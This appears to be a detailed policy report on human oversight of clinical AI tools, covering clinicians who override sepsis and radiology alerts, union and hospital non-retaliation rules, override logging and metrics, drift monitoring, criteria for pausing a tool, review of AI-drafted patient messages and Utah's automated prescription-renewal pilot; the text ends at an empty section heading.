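| Who judged | Dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| American adults | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 | 0.24 (not significant) |
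| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 | 0.76 |

When the treatment and outcome were the same, Americans thought less of a physician who had gone against the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues instead emphasize that when the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, Americans rated physicians who accepted it (5.16) and physicians who rejected it (5.03) about equally. The ratings were close because physicians who rejected the advice were rated lower for disagreeing with the AI but higher for giving standard care.

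A clinician who overrides a tool to give standard care therefore seems fairly safe, and the riskiest override is one that departs from both the tool and usual practice. Even the physician who did that averaged 4.74, on the favorable side of the scale. But these ratings come from people who read about one cancer case online, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other.

Grayson Baird, a coauthor of both brain bleed studies, thinks the consequences of disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from doing it. Patients then suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary follow-up tests.

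### Who else may be responsible

Surgeons tend to accept that they are the "captain of the ship," according to the interview studies that Hashimoto and colleagues cite. Radiologists are more divided. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

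The case for sharing responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm. Suppose a sepsis model tends to miss sepsis in dialysis patients, and a nurse relies on its silence. Under the approach that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, a court might ask three separate questions:

- Did the developer test the model properly and warn buyers about dialysis patients?
- Did the hospital check that the model suited its patients, install updates and withdraw it if it performed badly?
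- Would a careful nurse have noticed that the patient was getting sicker?

More than one party could be at fault, so they might share liability. But a vendor's contract can disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the vendor's losses. A hospital that signs such a contract has more to lose if a court finds the tool at fault, so it may be tempted to blame a nurse involved instead. The nurse should have access to a lawyer who doesn't also represent the hospital.

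### What two union contracts enforce

Under Article 42 of the nurses' contract published by the University of California (2026), which covers AI, technology "shall not limit the Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment" in assessing patients or in planning and carrying out their care. The article sets no penalty for breaking this rule, so enforcement depends on the contract's rules on discipline and complaints.

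Suppose a nurse at one of the university's hospitals declines a sepsis protocol and her manager gives her a written warning. If she has finished her probation, the university needs "just cause" to discipline her. She has 30 days to file a formal grievance, a claim that the university broke the contract. The university normally has to meet with her within 15 days of receiving it and reply in writing within another 15. She can then appeal, and the contract provides for arbitration. The university might argue that its protocol, rather than the software, limited her judgment. She could lose on that point because Article 42, which covers the use of technology, doesn't mention protocols attached to an alert.

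The contract also leaves three gaps:

- An oral reprimand or a counseling memo counts as "corrective action," which a nurse cannot challenge through a grievance. She can attach a written response, but the memo goes into her file for at least two years.
- The just-cause rule does not cover nurses on probation, who are probably the least willing to contradict an alert.
- The ban on reprisals protects nurses who use the grievance procedure. A nurse who emails a tool's owner about a dangerous alert has not filed a grievance, so she would have to rely on the just-cause rule or whistleblower law.

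Kaiser's 2025 agreement with its alliance of unions is weaker on overrides but addresses monitoring. It calls for human evaluation of AI and "the ability to intervene, as appropriate," but doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. According to the text reproduced by Kochan and colleagues, Kaiser must also tell the union about "any new AI technology that will be implemented for monitoring productivity and/or performance." Workers have to pursue disputes about this through their local contracts because the national agreement's procedures don't apply. The clause only requires notice, so it doesn't stop a manager from using the data to discipline someone.

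Other unions have won similar terms. Contracts for nurses at Stanford's hospitals bar technology from replacing their clinical judgment, according to the union's account in Local News Matters (2025). At Northwell's South Shore University Hospital in New York, nurses can review AI tools before the hospital introduces them, according to Kane, the executive director of their union. National Nurses United says Mission Hospital's 2024 contract bars AI without union approval. That would be much stronger, but such summaries need checking against the contract. National Nurses United said the University of California contract guaranteed nurses a central role in choosing technology, but the text entitles their representatives to participate and make recommendations.

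### Promises a hospital can make

A hospital doesn't need a union to adopt a non-retaliation policy. In its proposed bill of rights, National Nurses United wants clinicians to be able to override AI "when doing so is clinically appropriate, without the threat of discipline or discharge." The weak point is "clinically appropriate," since a manager could decide after a bad outcome that the override was not. The hypothetical hospital could write this instead:

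> The hospital will not dismiss, discipline, reprimand, reassign or mark down a clinician for overriding an AI recommendation or reporting an AI tool in good faith, even if the recommendation proves correct. Peer reviewers may still examine whether the clinician took reasonable care of the patient.

This wording covers reprimands and reassignments, which are easy to impose without a formal process. It protects clinicians who report a tool as well as those who override it, whether or not they turn out to be right. To enforce it, the hospital could require the chief nursing or medical officer to approve any penalty against someone who has recently reported a tool. That officer should not be the tool's sponsor.

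Confidential reporting helps clinicians who don't trust the hospital's policy to protect them. Reports could bypass the ward manager and go to the tool's clinical owner, and a patient safety officer could hold the reporter's name. Full anonymity is safer for the reporter but makes it impossible to ask her what happened, and on a small ward the details may identify her anyway. Federal law generally keeps reports that a hospital prepares for a registered patient safety organization out of malpractice suits, but it doesn't protect the medical record. So a nurse should put the clinical reason for an override in the chart and any complaints about the software in the safety report.

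Indemnity is a promise to pay someone's legal costs and damages. Hospitals usually cover their employees, but many doctors in American hospitals are not employees and carry their own insurance. Indemnity should cover clinicians whether they follow a tool or reject it, because covering only those who follow it would reward them for agreeing with it. Indemnity only partly relieves a nurse's fear, because it can't protect her license or reputation.

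Clinicians also need time to handle disagreements with a tool. The radiologist with eight per shift should have 40 minutes taken off her productivity target. Training needs protected time too. Under the University of California contract, a nurse who can't finish technology training because of her patients "may request assistance," but that wording doesn't entitle her to it. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest certifying clinicians to use specific tools, which would give them evidence of competence if a patient sued. But requiring certification would leave a clinician legally exposed if her hospital never gave her time to complete it.

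The hospital should limit who can see individual override records. Staff who check the tool's performance rarely need clinicians' names, and ward managers shouldn't be able to browse the records. Peer reviewers could open a named record after a patient is harmed or when someone raises a specific concern about a clinician's care.

### Judging the decision rather than the disagreement

Managers may object that these protections would shelter clinicians who ignore good advice. The concern is fair, since physicians in the dermatology study rejected many of the AI's correct answers. A hospital that never examined overrides would leave such mistakes uncorrected.

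Measuring how often clinicians agree with the tool would not find the careless ones. Suppose two nurses at the hypothetical hospital each get 27 sepsis alerts, of which 8 are correct:

| | Follows | Declines | Agreement with the tool | Right decisions | Sepsis patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 27 | 0 | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| Second nurse | 12 | 15 | 44% | 21 | 1 |

The first nurse may be cautious, or she may click "accept" without checking the patients. The second was right far more often but missed a patient with sepsis. Whether she did anything wrong depends on what she did at that patient's bedside, which these figures don't record.

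Peer reviewers from her own profession could find out by asking four questions:

1. Did she assess the patient?
2. Did she check the important facts available to her, including those that supported the alert?
3. Could a reasonably careful colleague have made the same choice with that information?
4. Did she tell the physician and arrange to check the patient again?

Reviewers should answer these questions before learning how the patient did or whether the alert was correct, since a bad outcome can make a reasonable choice look careless. They should also review some cases in which the clinician followed the tool, because reviewing only overrides would penalize clinicians for disagreeing with it.

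Hart would pass easily because he based his refusal on what he saw at the bedside. A nurse who dismisses her third alert of the night without looking at the patient would fail the first question, even if the patient turned out to be fine. The first time, the hospital should probably coach her and look into why the ward gets so many false alerts. If she keeps doing it, the hospital can discipline her for not assessing her patients, and the non-retaliation policy would not protect her.

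## Monitoring overrides and harm, and stopping a tool

Peer reviewers use records to examine how one nurse handled one patient. Combined over months, the same records can help a hospital judge whether a tool still works, whether staff catch its mistakes and whether to switch it off. The software has to store these records at the time, because nobody can work out later what was on a nurse's screen.

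### What to log for each recommendation

*Learning from Disagreement*, the April 2026 paper from the company Altitude, treats overrides as valuable information and focuses on chronic disease. Its record for each recommendation contains the patient's condition, the advice, the clinician's response, what she did, who she was, her work setting and how the patient fared. Clinicians can accept, reject or modify the advice. According to the paper, modifications are the most informative response because they suggest both that the advice was nearly right and how to improve it.

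A hospital should also log the software version and the time the advice reached someone. For the dialysis patient in bed 14, the log might contain this:

| Field | Entry for bed 14 | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software version and alert threshold that night | An update can change the number of alerts even if the patients stay the same |
| Output | Score, time and the readings behind it | Staff can check later whether the readings were right |
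| Who saw it | Nurse at 2:12 a.m., physician at 2:34 a.m. | Nobody can override an alert that nobody opened |
| Action | Nurse accepted blood tests and declined fluids; physician ordered antibiotics | "Accepted" or "overridden" alone would lose half the decision |
| Reason | "Possible infection"; "could harm this patient" | A lack of time is different from a disagreement |
| Outcome | Culture results, organ function over the next two days, reviewers' verdict on sepsis | Without it, nobody knows who was right |

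The log should also keep the scores that did not trigger an alert. Otherwise it will have no record of the 10 sepsis patients the tool misses each month.

### Why an override rate says little

Suppose two wards each get 135 alerts, 40 of them correct. Nurses on one ward reject exactly the 95 false alerts, while nurses on the other reject 70% of their alerts at random.

| | Override rate | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected |
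|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning ward | 70% | 95 of 95 | 0 of 40 |
| Random ward | 70% | 67 of 95 | 28 of 40 |

The override rates are the same, but the random ward has dismissed 28 alerts about patients who have sepsis. To tell the wards apart, the hospital needs two measures:

rejection of wrong advice = false alerts rejected / all false alerts

acceptance of right advice = correct alerts accepted / all correct alerts

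The discerning ward scores 100% on both. The random ward scores 70% on the first and 30% on the second. The override rate blends the two measures:

override rate = (share of alerts that are false × rejection of wrong advice) + (share that are correct × (1 − acceptance of right advice))

Many combinations of rejected correct and false alerts give the same override rate. A ward that rejected all 40 correct alerts and 55 of the false ones would also have an override rate of 70%.

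Adding the two measures gives a quick test of judgment. Nurses who reject alerts at random score about 100, however many they reject, and perfect judgment scores 200. In the dermatology study, the total was 129 for decisions in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

The override rate also depends on the tool's accuracy. At the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, 85.5% of the sepsis alerts were false, so nurses with perfect judgment would have overridden that many. A manager who saw that override rate might suspect alert fatigue and urge the nurses to comply.

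Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, similarly doubts rules that require a clinician to look at every X-ray an AI tool interprets. A brief glance would satisfy such a rule, but the hospital would not learn how often reviewers catch serious errors, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). A hospital can measure this by tracking how often clinicians reject the tool's wrong advice.

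Both measures need a lot of data. If a ward accepts 30 of 40 correct alerts, its acceptance rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. For a nurse who accepts 7 of 8, the range is 53% to 98%. Hospitals can use these measures to compare large groups over several months, but not to discipline individuals.

### How treatment hides whether an alert was right

Someone has to establish whether each alert was right. A later CT scan can often confirm or rule out a suspected fracture, but for sepsis, the way staff respond to the alert can change what the record shows. The usual definition of sepsis relies on cultures and antibiotics as well as organ function, so following a false alert can make it count as correct, as in a test on live data. If a nurse rejects a correct alert and nobody takes cultures, the record will show no sepsis, and her rejection will look right.

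Both errors make the staff look better than they are. The random ward accepted 40 alerts, of which 12 were correct and 28 were false. Suppose 7 of the 28 patients with false alerts are wrongly recorded as having sepsis, and 7 of the 28 sepsis patients whose alerts the nurses rejected are never diagnosed. The record will then show that the ward accepted 19 of 40 correct alerts (48%) and rejected 74 of 95 false ones (78%). These percentages add up to 126, so a ward that rejects alerts at random looks almost as discerning as the physicians in the dermatology study.

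Treatment can also make good decisions look bad. If a nurse follows a correct alert and early antibiotics stop the infection before it damages any organs, the patient won't meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will count as false.

The same problem affects estimates of the tool's accuracy. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how Epic's first sepsis model performed when tested only on data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or medical tests. The model did no better than a coin toss on those data, so an accuracy figure for the whole hospital stay would have made it look more useful than it was.

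The best remedy is for clinicians to review a random sample of charts without knowing how the nurse responded. Each month they could review 20 accepted alerts, 20 rejected alerts and 20 patients with no alert, which would take 15 hours at 15 minutes per chart. Some patients who had no cultures will still be hard to classify, and reviewers should record those cases as unclear rather than guess.

Finding out whether overrides harm patients is harder still. Nurses are more likely to follow an alert when the patient looks ill, so patients may die more often when nurses follow the alert than when they override it, even if following it helps. *Learning from Disagreement* therefore calls for causal methods, such as comparing patients who were equally sick when the alert appeared.

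### Feeding overrides back into the tool

A vendor or hospital might use the override log to retrain a tool so that it stops giving advice clinicians reject. The danger is that clinicians reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Learning from Disagreement* distinguishes five, shown here with examples from sepsis care:

| Reason for the override | Example | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
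| The clinician has information the tool lacks | The nurse sees a dialysis catheter | The tool's data |
| She has the same information but judges it differently | She thinks surgery explains the fever | Possibly the advice |
| She lacks time or staff | Nobody is free to draw blood for an hour | The workflow |
| A hospital rule takes priority | The patient has a comfort-care order | The tool's information about hospital rules |
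| She lacks the skill or confidence to act | A new nurse has never run the protocol | Training and support |

An override is direct evidence against the advice only when the clinician's judgment differed from it. The log is an unreliable record of the reason, because a nurse who lacks confidence is unlikely to tap "I don't know how."

The paper uses the term "suppression bias" for the loss of correct recommendations when a system treats all overrides alike. In its example, guidelines recommend a heart failure drug that many primary care clinicians have never started on their own. If 35 of 50 clinicians refer patients to a cardiologist instead, a simple system will learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug. Clinicians would then lose correct advice where they most need help following it.

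The proposed remedy gives more weight to skilled clinicians' responses. The system estimates each clinician's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, then adds an amount that rises with skill to a baseline weight. In a weighted vote, the 15 skilled clinicians can outvote the other 35 only if each of their responses counts more than 2.3 times as much. The remedy therefore depends on how steeply the weights increase with skill, and nobody can set the increase correctly without knowing something about which advice is right.

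A more serious problem for clinicians' authority is that the system estimates skill partly from how well a clinician's choices match the model's predictions. An expert who keeps rejecting a faulty tool's advice could therefore look unskilled, and her objections would count for less. The paper acknowledges that this is circular and proposes checking the model against patients' outcomes, but treatment can distort those too. It also warns that if experienced clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting will amplify it.

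If a tool wrongly stops giving a piece of advice, the mistake won't appear in the log, because clinicians have nothing to accept or reject. Suppose nurses dismiss most sepsis alerts for dialysis patients, and the vendor retrains the model to stop flagging them. The override rate on the dashboard will fall, but sepsis in these patients will go unflagged. The paper recommends tracking the recommendations that a system has stopped making and testing them on separate cases. A hospital should also treat a retrained model as a new version and test it silently before use.

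The framework grew out of the company's work, but the paper reports no trial of it, and the percentages in the paper are illustrative. The paper's warnings are more useful to hospitals than its proposed solution.

### Noticing drift

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time caused by changes in patients, practice, data or software. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, gives examples of each. A routine update to the record system can alter the definition of a variable the model uses. A hospital that buys rural practices may start admitting different patients. New payment rules can lead staff to record sepsis more often, and a new set of standard orders can change when staff run tests.

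The letter divides the work of noticing drift between the governance committee, which tracks accuracy and planned IT changes, and clinicians, who report unusual patients and output that no longer fits their own judgment. The committee should also tell clinicians what it did about their reports, because clinicians who hear nothing back are less likely to report again.

Clinicians will miss some drift in a model's performance. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took an intensive care sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and gave seven more false alarms than it would have in the earlier period. A nurse might notice the extra false alarms but probably wouldn't notice the extra missed case.

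The number of alerts is the quickest statistic to check. The hypothetical hospital averages 135 a month, and if only chance affected the count, it would usually fall between about 112 and 158. The hospital should investigate a month with 190 alerts, but it can't tell from the count whether the tool has got worse or the patients are sicker. To find out, it needs the chart reviews, which take weeks.

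### Reporting a suspected error

Harm involving AI is easy to miss. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often don't know a tool was used in their care, and staff may not know either, so people reporting harm may blame a nurse or leave out the software.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reporting system rather than build a separate one. When someone flags an event, an AI clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's clinical and model owners join the usual safety review. The clinical reviewer records the event's severity, its cause, the steps to prevent a repeat and the potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt. The owners then make the changes. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

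Clinical and technical staff need to review these events together. Suppose a nurse reports that the sepsis protocol recommended fluids for a patient on dialysis. A physician can explain why the fluids might be dangerous, and a data scientist can explain that the model doesn't use dialysis status as an input. Working alone, the data scientist might conclude that the software had worked as designed.

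Duke keeps a separate database for complaints that are not safety events, such as a confusing screen, possible unfairness or a poor fit with the workflow. Dashboards show trends in complaints, safety events and serious events by tool, location and severity. They adjust the counts for scale so that a hospital doesn't look dangerous just because it is busy. Even then, a ward may have many reports because its staff are better at reporting problems.

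Joyce and colleagues don't report how many events Duke has flagged or whether harm has fallen. The flag also works only if the reporter suspects that AI was involved, which is unlikely when a tool gives no alert for a sick patient. A hospital could look for these missed cases by checking the stored scores of every patient who dies of sepsis or goes to intensive care with it.

Some faults only become obvious when they appear in many hospitals. ECRI's reporting service for medical devices dates from 1972. In August 2026, ECRI announced in *ECRI Expands Problem Reporting Network* that the service would also collect errors and near misses involving AI. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found and can issue a public hazard report. Schabacker said ECRI had begun receiving AI reports by November, but he didn't say how many.

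ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how common errors are, but it is worrying that a third of respondents in these jobs could not say whether they had seen one.

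The Food and Drug Administration has also contracted ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. In November, Schabacker was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method and gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management.

Little research shows which kind of monitoring works best. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies in English published by February 2026 and found 18 that met their criteria. Only some followed tools in live use. The rest covered tools running without guiding care, statistical methods for monitoring, tests of robustness, or governance and staff readiness. The evidence from live use came mostly from radiology and wealthy countries. The review left out hospitals' internal reports and regulators' databases, so there is probably more monitoring than it found.

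### Planning how to stop a tool

El Arab and colleagues also found that monitoring was more useful when tied to a way of fixing problems. A hospital should therefore decide before launch which results will trigger which actions. Otherwise, staff will argue about what counts as serious while the tool keeps running. Ngwu lists possible triggers, including a rise in false positives, important missed cases, worse results for some groups and changes in the software's behavior. The responses range from recalibrating the tool to withdrawing it.

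The hypothetical hospital could adopt these rules for its sepsis alert:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The share of patients with an alert is 50% above normal for three days | The clinical owner reviews recent alerts within a day and may propose a higher threshold |
| Fewer than 20% of a month's alerts are correct | The committee reviews the threshold and any recent update |
| The tool misses more than half of sepsis cases in a group, such as dialysis patients | Staff screen that group by hand |
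| Scores rely on missing or outdated readings, or the vendor installs an update without approval | Staff pause the alert immediately |
| The tool may have contributed to serious harm | Staff pause the alert on the affected wards until the joint review |

These numbers are examples, and each involves a trade-off. If 30% of alerts are still correct, the 20% trigger will go off by chance in fewer than 1 month in 100. But if the true figure has fallen to 20%, the trigger has only about a 50% chance of going off in the first month. A 25% trigger would detect the drop sooner but cause more false alarms.

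At night, the supervisor or on-call physician who can pause the alert won't have monthly statistics. They need triggers they can see, such as alerts that cite another patient's results or an unusually high number of alerts. The hospital normally gets about two a night, so ten would almost never happen by chance. Health Data Management recommends drills. A drill might show that the night supervisor doesn't have the password to switch the alert off.

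A hospital can often restrict a tool instead of stopping it. It could turn off the alert on one ward, raise the threshold, or keep the blood tests but drop the fluids. At the Boston-area hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours of the hospital stay. If false alerts about patients who had been there for days overwhelmed ward nurses, a similar hospital could limit the alert to the first 12 hours and still cover most cases.

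If the hospital stops the alert, staff need another way to find sepsis. If patients stay four days on average, the hospital has about 130 in its beds. Screening each of them by hand twice a night, at two minutes per check, would take almost nine hours of nursing time, compared with at most an hour to handle two or three alerts at 20 minutes each. Nurses could combine some of the screening with their routine checks, but a hospital that relies on manual screening for weeks will need more staff.

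Everyone who uses the alert has to know that it is off. An email won't reach a nurse in the middle of a shift, so the message should appear where the score normally does: "Sepsis alert off since 11:40 p.m. Screen every patient by hand." Staff should also hear about it at handover, and the hospital should notify the vendor, since the same fault may affect other customers.

The model can keep running in silent mode during a pause, which gives the hospital fresh test data. Before anyone restarts the alert, the technical owner should find the cause, test the repair on records from the period of the fault, and run the repaired version silently. Two weeks of silent running would produce only about 63 hidden alerts. If 30% of those were correct, the true rate could be roughly 19% to 41%, so a short test can rule out a severe fault but not a modest decline. The hospital should keep reviewing extra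 charts for a few months after the restart.

### Michigan's sepsis alert in 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt "untenable," according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

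Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the number of alerts really had risen. They combined data from Michigan and three other health systems, lined up by the week of each one's first COVID-19 case:

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
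| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Daily alerts rose by 43% from three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The nurses' reports are consistent with these changes across the four systems.

The published accounts disagree about whether the alerts were wrong. In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues describe "spurious alerting" and explain that COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, but it notes that hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more likely to set off alerts, perhaps correctly. Even correct alerts might not have helped much, because the hospitals had designed their sepsis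 protocols for bacterial infections. The case is good evidence that nurses noticed a surge in alerts and that the hospital acted on their reports, but not that the model had become less accurate.

The accounts also differ on how final the decision was. The study describes the alerts as "paused," while the letter says the hospital's AI committee decided to "decommission" the model. Karandeep Singh, who led the committee, co-wrote both. In Piatek's article about the later study, he describes Michigan's alert threshold in the present tense, which suggests the alerts had resumed.

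A trigger set in advance might have prompted an earlier review. Two weeks after the first case, the share of patients with an alert across the 24 hospitals was more than half again as high as before the pandemic, because the wards were emptying. The total number of alerts had risen by only 9%, which is easy to dismiss. Michigan's own numbers may have differed, but a hospital that tracked only the total would have noticed the problem about a week later than one that tracked the share.

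None of these accounts describes what replaced the alerts or what happened to patients with sepsis while the alerts were off, so nobody can say whether the shutdown did more good than harm.

### The cost of stopping a useful tool

Some evidence suggests that sepsis alerts save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a different sepsis model, TREWS, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Healthcare Innovation reported in 2021 that Epic had cited a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients with its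 own system.

These figures may overstate the benefit. Hospitals often introduce alerts along with better training and new protocols, which could account for some of the lives saved. In the TREWS study, clinicians chose which alerts to act on, and they may have delayed in the cases that were hardest to recognize or treat.

Suppose, though, that the pooled estimate applies to the hypothetical hospital and that 14% of its 50 monthly sepsis patients die with the alert running. Without the alert, about 17% would die, or one to two more patients a month. Pausing it for one 12-hour night would lead to far fewer extra deaths, about one for every 37 such nights, even if screening by hand caught nobody. That supports letting the night supervisor pause the alert without anyone else's approval, but the hospital should not let the pause last for months.

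On these assumptions, a large increase in false alerts would not by itself justify a long shutdown. If false alerts doubled from 95 to 190 a month, nurses would spend about 32 extra hours on them. Few people would accept one or two deaths a month to avoid that burden. The hospital would do better to raise the alert threshold or add staff while it looks for the cause.

The case for turning off a tool is stronger if the tool was never much use. In Michigan's own test of Epic's first sepsis model, on patients from before the pandemic, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Turning off that model would probably lead to fewer deaths than turning off a good one, and it would free nurses during a crisis. A hospital needs to know how much its tool helps before it can judge how much harm a pause would do.

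Every pause should therefore have a deadline. Without one, a tool could stay off indefinitely even though nobody approved its withdrawal. At the hypothetical hospital, the committee could have 30 days to restart, restrict or withdraw the alert and publish its reasons to staff. If the committee misses the deadline, the decision should go to the chief medical officer.

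## Oversight when no clinician checks every output

The hypothetical hospital's sepsis model produces 135 alerts a month, few enough for someone to look at each patient. A language model that drafts replies to patients' messages could produce more drafts than that in a day for three doctors. If a doctor gets 60 drafts a day and spends two minutes checking each one, review takes her two hours.

The hospital probably bought the AI drafting tool to save time. If a doctor has 60 replies to send and would need three minutes to write each one herself, spending two minutes carefully checking each draft instead saves her an hour. Cutting each check to 20 seconds would save another hour and 40 minutes, so a busy doctor has a strong reason to skim. In 20 seconds she can see that a draft reads well, but she can't look up a lab result.

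Skimming also feels safe because serious errors are rare. Suppose 1% of drafts contain one. A doctor who sends about 300 drafts unread in a five-day week will send about three with serious errors. If she reads the drafts and catches two of the three, one still goes out. Across 50 doctors, about 50 seriously wrong messages go out each week, each approved by a clinician.

Many of these errors are hard to spot from the text alone. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* gives hypothetical examples of drafts that are too reassuring, miss signs that a patient needs urgent care or conflict with local triage rules. In another example, a fluent summary of a patient's history leaves out a recent change in medication. A doctor can check a visit note against her memory of the visit, but by the end of the day she may be trying to remember 20 visits. If she signs a note with the wrong dose,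 the next clinician will probably trust it, and the next AI summary may repeat the error.

More time doesn't guarantee that clinicians will catch an AI's errors. Physicians in a trial in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case and still did much worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice.

A hospital can run a similar test on its own message drafts. In a training copy of the system, it could mix 10 drafts containing known errors with 90 sound ones and count how many errors each group of doctors corrects. Like an override rate, the share of real drafts that doctors send unchanged doesn't show how carefully they check.

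### What can replace a check on every output

The simplest alternative is to check a random sample. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, the chance that 100 randomly chosen drafts contain none is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Larger samples are more reliable but take longer:

| Drafts checked | Chance that none has a serious error | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
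| 60 | 55% | 2 hours |
| 100 | 37% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 5% | 10 hours |
| 500 | 0.7% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

These figures assume that reviewers catch every error in the drafts they read. If they catch only two-thirds, the chance of finding no errors in 100 drafts rises from 37% to 51%. Even if reviewers catch every error, a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, so it offers little reassurance.

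Sampling measures how well a tool works but protects few patients. With 50 doctors, the hospital sends 3,000 messages a day, of which about 30 contain a serious error. Reviewing a sample of 300 messages would catch about three of those errors. The other 27 or so patients would still get bad advice, although the hospital may learn enough to fix the tool.

Reviewers can find more errors by looking where errors are likely or dangerous. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes four grounds for closer review: how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it in time, how uncertain or disputed the output is, and whether the tool may perform worse for some groups. For patient messages, the hospital might send a doctor every draft that mentions chest pain, pregnancy or a change of dose. Suppose these rules select 300 of the day's 3,000 drafts, and those 300 contain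 18 of the 30 errors. Reviewers could then find up to 18 errors in the same ten hours, instead of three.

The remaining 12 would be in drafts that looked routine. A hospital that reviewed only the selected drafts would miss them, so it also needs to review a small random sample of the rest. Triggers based on the tool's confidence would also miss any mistake it made with high confidence.

Software can do some of the checking on every output. A simple program can compare each drug and dose in a draft with the patient's medication list. A second language model can look for subtler problems, but the two models may share blind spots, as clinicians and models do. Hospitals should test such a checker with planted errors too.

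Limits on what a tool may do are more dependable because they don't rely on anyone noticing a mistake. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts tasks into four tiers. Within set rules, software could carry out some low-risk steps on its own, such as scheduling follow-up visits. A clinician would review drafted notes before signing them and would have to explicitly accept, change or reject a suggested diagnosis. Final diagnoses, chemotherapy doses and the choice of treatment would stay with physicians. The framework is a proposal without trial data, and its tiers are examples for hospitals to adapt.

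Once a tool acts alone within limits, clinicians approve a protocol rather than each act. Utah is testing this with prescriptions.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The pilot serves patients directly, outside hospitals, but it is a detailed public example of a plan to remove doctors from individual decisions.

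The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against an electronic network, then asks the patient whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It then either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

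The AI system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The roughly 190 permitted drugs include vitamin D and antihistamines, but also blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

Doctronic wrote the proposal that contains most of these limits, and the state made it part of the agreement. The AI policy office can amend it in consultation with the state's licensing division. Several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, and the state adopted some of them, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

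Utah waived its own rules against AI prescribing but can't waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctors' review shrinks in stages. Utah has used similar stages for two other companies, Legion and Nolla Health. Legion's renewal system must refer patients to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes Nolla Health's app, which chooses a first prescription for acne from preapproved treatments applied to the skin.

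| Pilot | A physician approves each prescription first | Physicians review soon afterward | Physicians review samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement required | Monthly |
| Nolla Health | 100 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews | Weekly |

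Doctronic's agreement lists the statistics the company must report, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next stage. Legion's pass marks are an improvement because they let outsiders see whether the state is following its own rules.

### What the first results show

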